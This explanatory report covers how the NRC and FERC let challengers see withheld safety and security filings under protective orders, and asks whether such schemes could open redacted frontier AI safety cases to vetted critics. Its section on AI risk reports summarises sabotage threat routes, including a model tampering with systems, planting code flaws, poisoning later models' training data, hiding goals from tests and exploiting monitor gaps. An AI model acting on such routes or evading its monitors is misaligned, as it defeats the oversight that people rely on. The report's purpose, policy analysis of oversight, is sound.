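# Protective Orders and Restricted Access to Sensitive Safety Filings, and Their Possible Use for Frontier AI

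## Licensing hearings, safety cases and the parts kept from the public

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor or a hydroelectric dam in the United States needs a licence from a federal agency, and to get one it files a long technical argument that the plant will be safe. Most of that filing is usually public, but some parts are withheld because they describe guard posts and weak points, or a process that rivals would like to copy. Opponents of the licence can ask to read some of the withheld pages. They must show why they need them, promise in writing to keep them confidential, and in some cases pass a background check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and nuclear materials, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas and licenses hydroelectric projects, each run such a system.

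Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, now also write safety arguments and black out parts of them before publication. No US agency licenses these models, so critics have no hearing in which to request the missing parts. The question is whether arrangements like those used in nuclear and energy cases could let independent critics read those parts.

Critics cannot test a safety argument if its decisive evidence is redacted. When a developer reports that a safeguard stops nearly all attacks but withholds which ones got past it, readers can do little more than believe or disbelieve the claim. Yet if the developer publishes those details, attackers learn which attacks work, and competitors may learn how the safeguard was built.

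### Who does what in a licensing hearing

A licensing proceeding is the formal process in which an agency decides whether to grant, amend or renew a licence. The applicant has to prove its case. The agency's staff, mostly engineers and lawyers, check the application against the regulations. An intervenor is any other person or group the agency has admitted as a party. The presiding officer is the judge or board that runs the hearing and rules on disputes, including those over who may see what.

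The agency's staff and its judges are different people, which matters when a challenger thinks the staff missed something. At the NRC, the presiding officer is normally a Licensing Board. In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposal to speed up hearings, the Commission said it chose the boards because they are independent, Congress provided for them by statute, and they have legal and technical expertise. The losing side can appeal to the Commission and then, as the NRC explains, to the federal courts.

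To become a party to an NRC licensing hearing, a petitioner must show standing and submit at least one admissible contention. Standing means that the decision could harm the petitioner. The NRC's *Public Involvement in Hearings* asks petitioners to describe their property, financial or other interest and how the decision might affect it. A contention is a specific, supported objection. The petitioner must name the issue of law or fact, explain the basis for raising it, set out the supporting facts or expert opinion, and cite the particular documents that support it. To be admissible, the contention must also fall within the scope of the proceeding, show a genuine dispute with the applicant on a material issue, and entitle the petitioner to relief if it proves correct.

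It is harder for an expert with no personal stake to join a hearing. The presiding officer has discretion to admit them if another petitioner has already established standing and had a contention admitted. Most AI researchers who might want to challenge a safety case would probably be in this position, since few could point to a harm specific to them.

These rules were looser before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, when the NRC had very general standards for standing and contentions. The NRC re-examined those standards when hearings grew longer in the following years. The pressure for speed has continued. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), a rule that the Commission completed in October 2026 starts hearings as soon as practicable after a contention is admitted, instead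 of after the staff finish their technical review. An intervenor may therefore have to argue before the staff have finished their evaluation.

Secrecy can hinder petitioners because the contention rule requires them to cite specific documents, which the agency may have withheld. A protective order addresses this by letting named people see restricted material while limiting what they may do with it, typically by confining its use to the proceeding and keeping it out of public filings. They usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, a promise not to reveal the material or use it for anything else. They may first have to establish a need to know, which is a finding that the person needs the specific information for a permitted purpose.

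### Commenting and being a party

Members of the public can address an agency much more easily by writing to it. When the NRC proposed new hearing rules in March 2026, anyone had 30 days to comment, anonymously if they wished, without having to prove an interest or draft a contention. The agency committed to considering all comments that arrived on time.

Commenters are entitled only to have their comments considered. They cannot present evidence at a hearing or ask a judge to order the release of a document. The NRC posts comments exactly as it receives them and warns commenters to leave out confidential business information, so even a commenter who knew the contents of a withheld page could not use them in a comment.

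In NRC hearings, a person who is not a party may, if the presiding officer agrees, make an oral or written statement of position but may not otherwise participate. This is called a limited appearance, and it is the counterpart to public comment. A party can participate fully in resolving its admitted contentions, including by presenting evidence. People who speak of "letting critics into" the review of AI safety cases sometimes mean the right to comment and sometimes the rights of a party, but only a party's rights come with a judge who can rule on access.

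### Why agencies withhold things

Agencies keep material back for four main reasons.

Some of the material kept from the public is classified, which means an official has formally determined that its release would damage national security. Only people with a clearance may read it. Nuclear weapons design is the standard example.

A second kind of information is unclassified but still useful to an attacker. Safeguards Information (SGI) is nuclear security information, such as details of a plant's physical protection, that US law shields from public release. FERC's equivalent is Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII), which covers detailed engineering or vulnerability information about energy infrastructure.

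The third reason for withholding material is to protect trade secrets, whose disclosure would harm the company. The NRC's label Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information (SUNSI) covers both proprietary and security-related material, so it applies to this reason and the previous one.

The last category is personal data. The NRC asks participants to keep social security numbers, home addresses and personal phone numbers out of their filings, and critics of AI safety cases are unlikely to need this information.

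An enrichment plant near Eunice, New Mexico, shows how much of an application the NRC can withhold for these reasons. The plant's operator, Urenco USA, applied in August 2024 to handle more highly enriched uranium in its recycling and support systems. The NRC's *Louisiana Energy Services, LLC, dba Urenco USA; National Enrichment Facility* (2025), the notice that opened the case to challengers, lists six enclosures to the application. The public could read an affidavit, some marked-up pages of the safety analysis report and the environmental information. The NRC withheld the description of the proposed changes, the marked-up summary of the plant's integrated safety analysis, and the full updated summary. An integrated safety analysis is the operator's systematic account of what could go wrong and what would prevent it, so a challenger with a technical objection would want to read the withheld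 documents.

A freedom-of-information request would not have helped much. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason, but some records are exempt. Exemption 1 covers classified material, and exemption 3 covers material protected by another statute, including Safeguards Information (SGI) and Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and exemption 6 covers files whose release would invade someone's privacy. Agencies applying the act do not consider who is asking, so releasing a record to a careful physicist in effect releases it to everybody. A protective order can give the physicist access while keeping the record from the public.

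### What a frontier AI safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a risk report, a developer assesses the risks of its AI models, often using safety-case arguments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes some of the most detailed risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, calls for a risk report every three to six months. Each report must set out the threats considered, the evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, the protective measures and how well they work, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk.

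Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows what the argument looks like in practice. The threat is that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with its systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rests its case on four claims:

1. Its training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own.
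2. Its tests found no sign of such goals in this model.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
4. The model is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-range planning to do great harm under the company's monitoring.

Anthropic then examines eight routes to disaster, including planting flaws in code and poisoning the training data of later models, and grades the defences against each. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August the company had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

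The policy gives four grounds for redaction: legal obligations (including national security restrictions), intellectual property, public safety and privacy. These match the agencies' four reasons fairly closely, but different parties apply them. The NRC decides which parts of an applicant's filing to withhold, and a presiding officer can rule on access to them. Anthropic redacts its own report, though it commits to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI policy research organisation, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

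For a critic, the contents of a typical case sort roughly as follows.

| Part of the case | Can usually be published | Commercially sensitive | Could help misuse a model or defeat its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats considered | The harm and the main routes to it | Little | Detailed steps towards a weapon |
| Tests of the model | Kind of test, scores, known weaknesses | Unreleased testing methods | Prompts that drew out dangerous answers |
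| Training | General approach | Architecture, size, cost, training techniques | Openings for planting bad data |
| Safeguards and monitoring | What exists and roughly how much it covers | Tools built in-house | Gaps in coverage, ways to switch a monitor off |
| Conclusion | The risk rating and the reasoning | Facts about partners or customers | Little |

The fourth row causes most of the difficulty because whether a monitor has gaps is central to whether the model is safe, and a list of those gaps is what an attacker would most like to have. AI adds the risk that a future model might learn about the gaps from search results or training data. Anthropic left certain monitoring weaknesses out of the public version of its August 2026 report for this reason.

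A short example, invented for the purpose, shows what a reader is up against:

> *This example is invented.* "Our filter blocked 99.2% of [redacted] test requests for help with [redacted]. The requests that got through used [redacted]. We consider this acceptable because [redacted]."

The first blank hides the number of tests, without which the percentage is hard to interpret, since it could mean two failures in 250 requests or 400 in 50,000. It is hard to see how an attacker could use the number of tests. The second blank hides the name of the danger, and the third hides something close to a set of instructions. The fourth hides the argument itself, without which readers must take the passage on trust. A vetted critic, an outside challenger who is independent of the developer and approved to see restricted material, could read all four and report whether the argument holds up, without disclosing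 what the third blank hides.

The best evidence so far suggests that real redactions hide something that decisive less often than one might fear. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, read the unredacted sabotage report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it counted five redactions, four for intellectual property and one for public safety. It found that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding, though it thought part of one passage could safely have been published. The hidden text had no large influence on METR's conclusions.

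This evidence comes from one reviewer and one report. METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers did change its assessment. For example, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in its experiments on whether the model could carry out a hidden side task. That made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in the other experiments. The report had never included this information, so a critic who gained access only to the redacted passages would have missed it.

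Other redactions seem to hinder outside scrutiny more. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a broader document than the sabotage report, lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so outsiders cannot learn even its subject. Anthropic removed an entire incident from the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review of that report that Anthropic had one of its own Claude models write and then published. According to the review, the missing incident was among the most informative about the model's alignment, and Anthropic could have printed an abstracted version. A review by the developer's own product is weak evidence, but few people outside the company can contradict it.

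There are three main proposals for dealing with such gaps. One is to give vetted critics access under protective orders, as the NRC and FERC do. Another is confidential review by evaluators accepted by the developer, as METR was. The third is publication, and its supporters distrust any review behind closed doors. The three camps disagree about whether challengers with restricted access change decisions, whether they keep the secrets, whether they get access early enough for it to be useful, and whether anyone has the legal authority to grant it. Most of the practical experience with these questions comes from the NRC and FERC.

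## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives challengers access to security information

The NRC puts most of the unclassified material it withholds under one of two labels, Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information (SUNSI) or Safeguards Information (SGI), and the label largely determines what a challenger must do to see it. For SUNSI, a challenger has to explain why the public documents are not enough and usually has to promise in writing to keep the information confidential. For SGI, they also have to submit fingerprints, pass a background check and show that they, or an expert helping them, have the technical skill to use the information.

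### The law behind the two labels

SGI has its own statutory basis in section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1980. The section directs the NRC to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of a plant's detailed security measures, its procedures for controlling and accounting for nuclear material, and the location of certain equipment vital to safety. The NRC may use this power only where disclosure would make theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely, and it must apply the minimum restrictions needed. The NRC's physical security regulations, 10 CFR Part 73, define "need to know" and govern how people store and transmit SGI.

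The prohibition binds everyone, including people who hold no licence. Anyone who breaks the SGI rules faces a civil fine of up to $100,000 per violation under the Act, before adjustment for inflation. A wilful violation is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or 20 years if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A challenger who leaks SGI therefore risks prosecution as well as a claim for breaking an agreement.

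SUNSI is an administrative label with no statute of its own. The NRC withholds much of it under 10 CFR 2.390, which treats licensing records as public unless they fall under exceptions that closely follow those in the Freedom of Information Act. When Urenco applied in 2024, a company that wanted commercial information withheld had to mark the pages and file an affidavit giving its reasons. The NRC revised section 2.390 in November 2025 without first inviting public comment, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025).

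The penalties for leaking SUNSI are less severe and depend mostly on the agreement or protective order the person accepted. A presiding officer can reprimand or suspend a participant who disobeys, and a company might sue over a stolen trade secret.

Applicants first mark the security information in their own filings, and they sometimes mark it incorrectly. Purdue University applied in July 2023 to renew its licence for nuclear material used in research. According to the NRC's *Purdue University; License Renewal Application* (2024), the security markings were incorrect, and the university had to resubmit the whole application in September.

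### Why people who are not yet parties can ask

In most American lawsuits, the sides exchange confidential documents after the case has begun. That would be too late for many NRC petitioners, because they need an admissible contention to get into the hearing. Without early access, they could be denied a hearing for being too vague about a document that the agency had not let them read.

The NRC's proposed rule *Interlocutory Review of Rulings on Requests by Potential Parties* (2007) acknowledged that people might need SUNSI or SGI to meet the requirements for requesting a hearing. The agency's staff had drafted procedures under which each hearing notice would explain how to request withheld material by letter within a set time.

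The proposed rule also defined a "potential party" as someone who has requested a hearing or may intend to, and let potential parties appeal access rulings to the Commission immediately instead of waiting until the case ended. The NRC reasoned that requesters who were refused access might ultimately be denied a hearing, because they could then fail the tests for standing and contentions. Its rules already allowed an immediate appeal when a judge rejected a petition to intervene, but not after a ruling on access.

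The 2007 draft excluded cases about the planned repository for high-level nuclear waste and cases about the transfer of a licence from one company to another. For licence transfers, the Commission had already chosen a simpler method in its decisions on the FitzPatrick and Indian Point plants in New York. The applicant and the petitioners could negotiate a confidentiality agreement, and anyone could ask for a protective order if the talks failed. An AI developer and its critics could negotiate a similar agreement without any new law, but they would have no judge to turn to if the talks broke down.

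The staff also planned a "pre-clearance" process, which would have let people who expected to need SGI start their background checks before the NRC announced a hearing. The checks could take up to several months. The access orders that the NRC issued for Purdue in 2024 and Urenco in 2025 do not include this option. Both require requesters to submit the forms, fingerprints and fee with their request.

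The Commission completed the appeals rule in 2008, and the draft procedures became a standard order that the NRC attaches to hearing notices when an application contains withheld material. The order's wording hardly varies between cases. Purdue's application contained both SUNSI and SGI, and the NRC's order covered both. The owners of the Grand Gulf nuclear plant in Mississippi wanted to change how they store spent fuel, and the NRC's *Application for Amendments to Facility Operating Licenses* (2025) used the same text for their request, without the paragraphs on SGI.

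### Making a request in the Urenco case

The NRC published the Urenco notice on 10 January 2025. The company was already allowed to enrich uranium in its production systems to just under 10% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It now wanted to raise the limit for its recycling and support systems from 5.5% to the same level, and to drop interim controls under which it separately stored components exposed to the richer material. The notice described the application as containing SUNSI, but the attached order set out the procedure for SGI as well.

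People who needed the restricted pages had to act much sooner than people who did not. A potential party had 10 days to ask for access, and because the tenth day was a federal holiday, the deadline was 21 January. The NRC would consider a later request only if the requester showed good cause. Petitioners had until 11 March, 60 days after publication, to file contentions that did not depend on withheld material.

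The request was a letter to the NRC's Office of the Secretary, with a copy to the agency's lawyers. It had to identify the licensing action, give the requester's name and address, and describe the particular interest that the decision could harm. Someone asking for SUNSI also had to explain why the public versions of the documents would not be enough to write a contention.

Suppose a resident of Eunice feared an accidental chain reaction in the recycling systems. The resident could read enclosures 1, 3 and 6 of the application, including the marked-up pages of the safety analysis report (enclosure 3). The NRC withheld enclosures 2, 4 and 5, including the full integrated safety analysis summary (enclosure 5). The notice also listed a redacted copy of the staff's safety evaluation for the earlier approval. The resident could point to a claim in the marked-up pages, say that its supporting analysis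 was in enclosure 5, and explain that nobody could tell from the public pages which safeguard might fail.

The process is still somewhat circular, because requesters have to describe an objection before seeing the information they need to make it precise. The problem is worse for Safeguards Information (SGI), because the NRC requires each requester to explain why the information is necessary for "a specific contention" and warns that broad requests are unlikely to succeed. Under a similar test, a critic who asked an AI developer for every redacted passage would probably fail, but one who asked how many test requests a claimed 99.2% success rate was based on would have a better chance.

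SGI requesters must also show technical competence, meaning the knowledge, skill, training or education to use the material effectively. They can rely on a qualified expert for this, so a local group with no security engineer among its members can recruit one, though finding one within 10 days may be difficult.

Everyone who would see the SGI, including experts and assistants, then has to submit three things:

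- Form SF-85, a questionnaire that the federal government uses for people in non-sensitive jobs
- a fingerprint card signed in ink, for an FBI check of criminal records
- a payment of $369

A lawyer, an expert and an assistant would together pay $1,107. Each person's fee is based on the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's billing rates and was $310 in the Purdue case a year earlier. Some categories of people are exempt from the background check but must still establish a need to know. The NRC returns incomplete packages without processing them.

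The check is lighter than the one for a security clearance, which uses a much longer questionnaire. For a serious challenger, the short deadline and the need for a personal stake are therefore probably harder to overcome than the cost and paperwork.

### From the staff's decision to a contention

The NRC's staff had 10 days from receiving a request to decide whether the requester had established a need for SUNSI, or a need to know for SGI, and whether there was a reasonable basis to believe that the requester was likely to establish standing. The standing test requires less than proof, but it still excludes a specialist whom the decision could not harm, although such a specialist could gain access as the expert of someone with standing. A discretionary route also lets some people without standing into a hearing, but the NRC (2026) proposed in March to abolish it.

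If the answers were favourable, the staff began preparing the documents, which could include redacting them. The staff may remove the parts of an SGI document that the requester has no need to know, even after that person has passed the background check.

For SUNSI, the staff aimed to finish the documents and file a motion for a protective order with a draft non-disclosure agreement by day 40. For SGI, they had until day 190, mainly because of the background check, which the NRC's Office of Administration runs to decide whether each person is "trustworthy and reliable".

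Before letting an approved person take SGI away, the NRC would, where necessary, inspect the place and the system in which they planned to keep it. They could avoid the inspection by reading the material at a storage site the agency had already approved. A small group with no secure office would probably prefer this, though its expert would have to travel to the site whenever they wanted to check a detail.

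The timetable below combines the two tracks. "A" is the day the presiding officer, or another designated judge, rules on the protective order or reverses a refusal of access.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The NRC publishes the hearing notice and access order |
| 10 | Last day to request SUNSI or SGI |
| 20 | Staff tell the requester whether they accept the need and the likelihood of standing |
| 25 | Last day to challenge the staff's refusal, or their grant of SUNSI |
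| 30 | Staff reply to any challenge |
| 40 | SUNSI: staff finish preparing documents and file the draft agreement and motion for a protective order |
| 60 | Last day to petition to intervene, with all contentions that do not need withheld material |
| 190 | SGI: staff file the draft agreement and motion, or reject the person as untrustworthy or unreliable |
| 205 | Last day to seek reversal of that rejection |
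| A | Judge rules on the protective order or reverses a refusal |
| A+3 | Requesters file signed agreements and receive access |
| A+28 | Last day to file contentions based on the withheld material |
| A+53 | Other participants answer |
| A+60 | Requester replies; the decision on admitting the contentions follows |

The requester had 25 days after receiving the material to write contentions, or until the general deadline on day 60 if that was later, so only those who received the material before day 35 would get more than 25 days.

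Because the NRC set no date for A, the schedule in the table has no fixed end date. If the staff used all their time, a contention based on SUNSI would not be ready for a decision before day 100, and one based on SGI would not be ready before day 250. Any time the judge spent on the protective order would add to these totals. The NRC described the schedule as a general target, and the staff might finish earlier. Later orders may have different deadlines because, according to Newsroom America, the contested-hearing rule that the Commission completed in October 2026 applies to hearing opportunities that open once it takes effect.

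To become a party, someone who has been given access to the withheld pages must still establish standing in full and persuade the judge to admit at least one contention. A person could wait six months for Safeguards Information (SGI), study it for 25 days and then have every contention ruled inadmissible.

### SUNSI and SGI compared

| | SUNSI | SGI |
|---|---|---|
| Typical content | Proprietary, commercial and some security-related information | Detailed security measures, control of nuclear material, location of vital equipment |
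| Main legal basis | 10 CFR 2.390 | Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act; 10 CFR Part 73 |
| What the requester must show | Likely standing, and why public versions are not enough | Likely standing, need to know for a specific contention, and technical competence |
| Background check | None | Form SF-85, fingerprints and FBI criminal records check |
| Fee in January 2025 | None | $369 per person |
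| Target for the draft protective order | Day 40 | Day 190 |
| Storage | As the agreement or order provides | Inspected system or approved viewing site |
| Main penalties for a leak | Sanctions from the presiding officer; possible lawsuit | Sanctions, civil fines and criminal prosecution |

The NRC's division resembles the one in an AI safety case between commercially sensitive details and details that could help an attacker. A scheme for AI could likewise require background checks and viewing sites only for the second kind, and let critics read about training costs after signing an agreement. But the NRC's division does not fully separate out security information, since SUNSI includes some security-related material. In an AI safety case, a paragraph about how a monitor works might be both a trade secret and a guide to defeating the monitor, and somebody would have to decide which rules applied.

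### Who can appeal

A judge can overrule the NRC staff's decisions on access, which is important because the staff may later oppose the same requester's contention. When the staff refuse a request, they must immediately send the requester a brief written reason. The requester then has five days to challenge the refusal before the presiding officer. If the NRC has not yet appointed one, the challenge goes to the Chief Administrative Judge, who heads the panel from which the agency draws its Licensing Boards, or to another available judge. The agency can also designate a separate officer to hear access disputes.

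A separate procedure applies to people who fail the background check. Before making a final decision against them, the Office of Administration must show them the records it considered and let them correct or explain the contents. If it still rejects them, they can ask for a review.

Other parties, including the company, can also challenge a staff decision to grant access to SUNSI, but only within five days and only if the release would harm an interest of theirs that is "independent of the proceeding". Urenco could have objected that a requester's consultant also worked for a competitor and would learn how Urenco's process worked, but not that a well-informed contention might delay its licence. An AI developer under the same rule would have to show a similar harm, and embarrassment over a weak safety case would presumably not count.

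The access order gives other parties no such right to challenge the staff's decision to release SGI. This makes some sense, because the restrictions on SGI exist to protect the public from attack, not to protect a company's market position.

Under the appeal rule that grew out of the 2007 proposal, either side can appeal to the Commission after a judge rules on access. The requester can argue that the judge should have granted access, and the opposing party can argue that the judge should have refused all or part of it. Once anyone challenges a staff decision, the NRC replaces the special procedure with its ordinary process for litigating access disputes, and the target schedule becomes a poor guide to how long the case will take.

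### Confidential filings and closed sessions

After a challenger has read the withheld pages, their own filings may contain sensitive information too. NRC filings normally go on a public electronic docket unless the presiding officer orders otherwise, so a contention that quoted enclosure 5 would reveal what the NRC had withheld. Under a typical protective order, the challenger files such a contention on a non-public docket and sends it only to people who have signed the agreement. The challenger often also provides a redacted version for everyone else.

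Hearings are public by default, but a Licensing Board can close them while witnesses discuss protected material. Reporters must then leave, along with any members of the challenger's own organisation who lack access. The transcript of the closed part stays confidential, and the board may cut passages from the published version of its decision.

A lawyer for a residents' association might win or lose a case on evidence that they cannot describe to the residents. The residents can learn the result and some of the reasoning, but they must trust their lawyer and expert about the rest. An advocacy group that reviewed an AI safety case under such restrictions would need the same trust from its supporters.

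### What the June 2026 proposal would change

The NRC (2026) proposed looser rules for handling SGI in June, as part of a wider revision of its security requirements. The revision carries out Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump told the agency in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens in its reactor security rules. The NRC acknowledged that it had historically expected people to treat SGI much like classified information. It now considers this too restrictive, because SGI is unclassified and plants need only be able to resist attacks by non-state groups.

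At present, people may talk about SGI remotely only over NRC-approved technology. The proposal would let them use any commercially available system whose encryption meets FIPS 140, a federal standard, without asking the agency first. Draft guidance would cover precautions such as switching off recording and automatic transcription, and taking the call where only authorised people are present.

The NRC's proposal would also let licensees keep SGI on a protected system and view it from networked computers through a virtual desktop or "thin client", a terminal that displays a document without storing it. People currently have to store and process SGI on standalone computers. The protected system would need the security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology specifies for sensitive unclassified information.

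When the NRC explained the change to its computer rules, it cited the burden on companies designing new reactors and did not discuss intervenors. Challengers might still benefit, because a lawyer in New Mexico could discuss a security plan with an expert in Boston over an encrypted call, using software they already had. Remote viewing would help challengers only if the system's operator gave them an account. Both changes concern how authorised people handle SGI, so a new challenger would still have to show a need to know and pass the background check.

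The NRC had not issued a final rule by early December 2026. Comments were originally due on 27 July, but on 17 July the agency announced an extension in its *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker based on the NRC's planning page, listed 11 January 2027 as the expected date for the final rule. The tracker dates from 6 July, before the extension, so the rule may come later. Until it takes effect, anyone given access to SGI must still read it on a standalone computer and discuss it remotely only over NRC-approved equipment.

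## How the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission shares infrastructure information and uses protective orders

FERC accepts requests for restricted information from people who have no stake in any case. People who want to take part in a case can also ask the company directly. They sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company must send them the document within five business days unless someone objects. FERC does not routinely run the background checks that the NRC requires for Safeguards Information (SGI).

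### How energy records became restricted

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the public could read detailed specifications of energy facilities in FERC's files. Shortly after the attacks, according to its *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016), FERC took down the documents likely to contain these specifications and told people to file requests under the Freedom of Information Act instead. Most of the documents were probably exempt from release under that act, so in 2003 FERC issued Order No. 630, which set up a separate procedure for people with a legitimate need for the information.

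Congress gave the system its own statutory basis in December 2015, in the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act. The act required FERC to set criteria for designating information, prohibit its unauthorised disclosure, ensure that staff and commissioners who leaked it could face sanctions, and help governments and the industry share information with each other. Trade associations linked these provisions to what many considered an improper disclosure by a former FERC commissioner. The act also lets the Secretary of Energy designate information independently, and the Department of Energy (2018) later proposed its own procedures for doing so.

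FERC implemented the act through Order No. 833 in November 2016. It merged its existing category, which covered all kinds of energy infrastructure, with the act's new category for the electric grid to form Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, wanted a separate process for grid information. FERC refused, partly because details of a gas pipeline could help someone cut off gas to the power stations it supplies. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, asked for a rehearing. FERC denied the request but clarified several points, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Clarifies CEII Rules, Denies Rehearing*.

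FERC had still not updated the rule by June 2026, according to a joint petition for better CEII protections published by New England's grid operator, ISO New England (2026).

### What counts as CEII

Information about energy infrastructure qualifies as CEII if it passes four tests. It must:

- give specific engineering, vulnerability or design details about producing, moving or distributing energy
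- be potentially useful to someone planning an attack
- be exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act
- do more than give the facility's general location

Information about the high-voltage grid can also qualify under the FAST Act's broader definition, which covers systems whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition excludes classified information because it has its own rules.

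A facility's name is not normally CEII, but FERC makes exceptions for names and locations that are not publicly known. It gives the example of a spare transformer kept in a central store. FERC also rejected a request from trade associations to treat everything about compliance with grid reliability standards as CEII, because that could have included information that was not critical.

An analysis that relies on CEII becomes CEII itself only if it reveals the protected details or could reasonably be expected to lead to their disclosure. An engineer who had read a restricted study of a dam could therefore write that the study's flood assumptions were too optimistic, as long as the criticism did not show an attacker where the dam was weak. A similar rule would suit a critic of an AI safety case, who might want to publish a verdict on a safeguard without describing how to get past it.

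### How FERC designates it

The company decides what to mark for protection, but FERC requires it to explain why the information qualifies, propose how long the protection should last, and label the relevant pages "DO NOT RELEASE". The company must also separate the protected parts from the rest where feasible and, as far as practicable, file a redacted public version.

FERC then keeps the marked pages out of its public files without deciding whether the company was right to mark them. The CEII Coordinator, the official who runs the programme, usually decides that only when someone asks for the document. During the 2016 rulemaking, one commenter asked for a way to review markings when companies filed them. FERC replied that this would be too burdensome, since it received more than 7,000 CEII filings a year.

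FERC received only about 200 requests for CEII a year. If each request concerned one document, FERC would check about 3 in every 100 markings. One request can cover several documents, so the true share may be higher, but FERC probably never checks most markings. It therefore depends heavily on companies to mark their filings honestly, much as readers of AI risk reports depend on developers to redact those reports honestly.

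A designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. Pipeline companies wanted protection for the life of a pipeline, but FERC said the FAST Act requires a specific decision for each renewal. The time limit has little practical effect, because FERC keeps the information non-public after the five years until the Coordinator decides to lift the designation. The company can comment beforehand and appeal the decision.

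### Asking the CEII Coordinator

Suppose a company applies to renew its licence for a hydroelectric dam and marks its study of how the dam could fail as CEII. A dam engineer at a distant university, with no personal interest in the licence, wants to check the study. The engineer can ask FERC's CEII Coordinator for it, whether or not anyone is contesting the licence. An engineer in a similar position at the NRC would probably need to work as an expert for someone with standing.

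The request must include a detailed statement of need that explains what the requester wants to do with the information, why they cannot do it otherwise, whether other sources would be enough, and how long they will need it. The statement must also say whether they need the information for a particular proceeding and whether they need it urgently. The requester attaches a signed non-disclosure agreement and a signed statement that the request is accurate, and the Coordinator may ask for their date and place of birth.

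The Coordinator checks whether the study is CEII and, if so, weighs the engineer's need for it against its sensitivity. The company has at least five business days to comment, and FERC must give it at least five business days' notice before releasing anything, so even a straightforward approval could take two weeks. The Coordinator can attach conditions to the release.

Once FERC has verified a requester, it does not ask for the same personal details or a new agreement for the rest of the calendar year, though it still reviews each new request separately. An organisation can make one request for all its employees if everyone who sees the material agrees to the same terms. The organisation can add people within a year of the original request, and the company has five business days to oppose each addition.

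During the rulemaking, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, wanted FERC to check requesters' criminal records and compare their names with terrorist watch lists. FERC declined to make these checks mandatory and said it would continue to verify people when it saw a need. It also rejected a proposal from trade associations to turn academics away and refer them to the owner of the infrastructure.

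FERC tries to answer requests within the time allowed for freedom-of-information requests, normally 20 working days. The deadline is not binding, and FERC pauses the count when it needs more information from the requester. Public interest groups complained in 2016 that it often took four to six months to get data from Form No. 715, in which utilities report on the planning of their transmission networks. Six months is nearly as long as the NRC's 190-day target for SGI.

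FERC did not report in its 2016 order how many requests it had granted or refused. It said only that people with a demonstrated need had received information and that it had withheld certain types in some instances. The figure of 200 requests a year therefore does not show how readily FERC grants access.

A requester who is refused has 20 business days to appeal to FERC's General Counsel, its chief lawyer, who normally has another 20 to decide. After that, the requester can go to court. The NRC lets a requester take a refusal to a judge inside the agency, which someone who doubts FERC's impartiality might reasonably prefer.

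Some people do not need the Coordinator's approval. Facility owners can get CEII about their own facilities from FERC's staff, and federal employees can get CEII for their work after signing an acknowledgement. Landowners can get detailed route maps of a project on or near their property without signing a non-disclosure agreement if they prove their property interest.

### Asking the company directly

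A conservation group that wants to contest the dam's licence can go to the company instead. This procedure comes from FERC's *Filing of Privileged Materials and Answers to Motions* (Order No. 769, 2012). It covers both CEII and privileged material, FERC's term for other information that a company says is exempt from public release, such as trade secrets. The two now have separate but nearly identical rules, 18 CFR 388.113 for CEII and 18 CFR 388.112 for privileged material.

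The procedure applies to complaints and to any other proceeding in which people have a right to intervene. The company must file a proposed protective agreement with the restricted document, or point to one already on file in the case. The group signs the agreement and sends it to the company with a written request and a copy of its motion to intervene. If nobody objects, the company must supply the complete document within five business days for CEII, or five days for privileged material.

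The group does not have to explain why it needs the study or wait until FERC has admitted the group to the case, so it can read the study before working out exactly what is wrong with it. People seeking withheld documents at the NRC often have to work out what is wrong with the documents before they can read them.

An objection can delay disclosure for much longer. Under FERC (2024), the company or anyone else can object to disclosure in general or to disclosure to a particular person. The company must then withhold the document from the people named in the objection until FERC or another authorised decision-maker orders its release. The rules set no deadline for that ruling and do not limit the grounds for objecting. At the NRC, a company can challenge the release of Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information (SUNSI) only if the release would harm an interest independent of the proceeding.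 A company that wanted to delay its critics could probably do so more easily at FERC.

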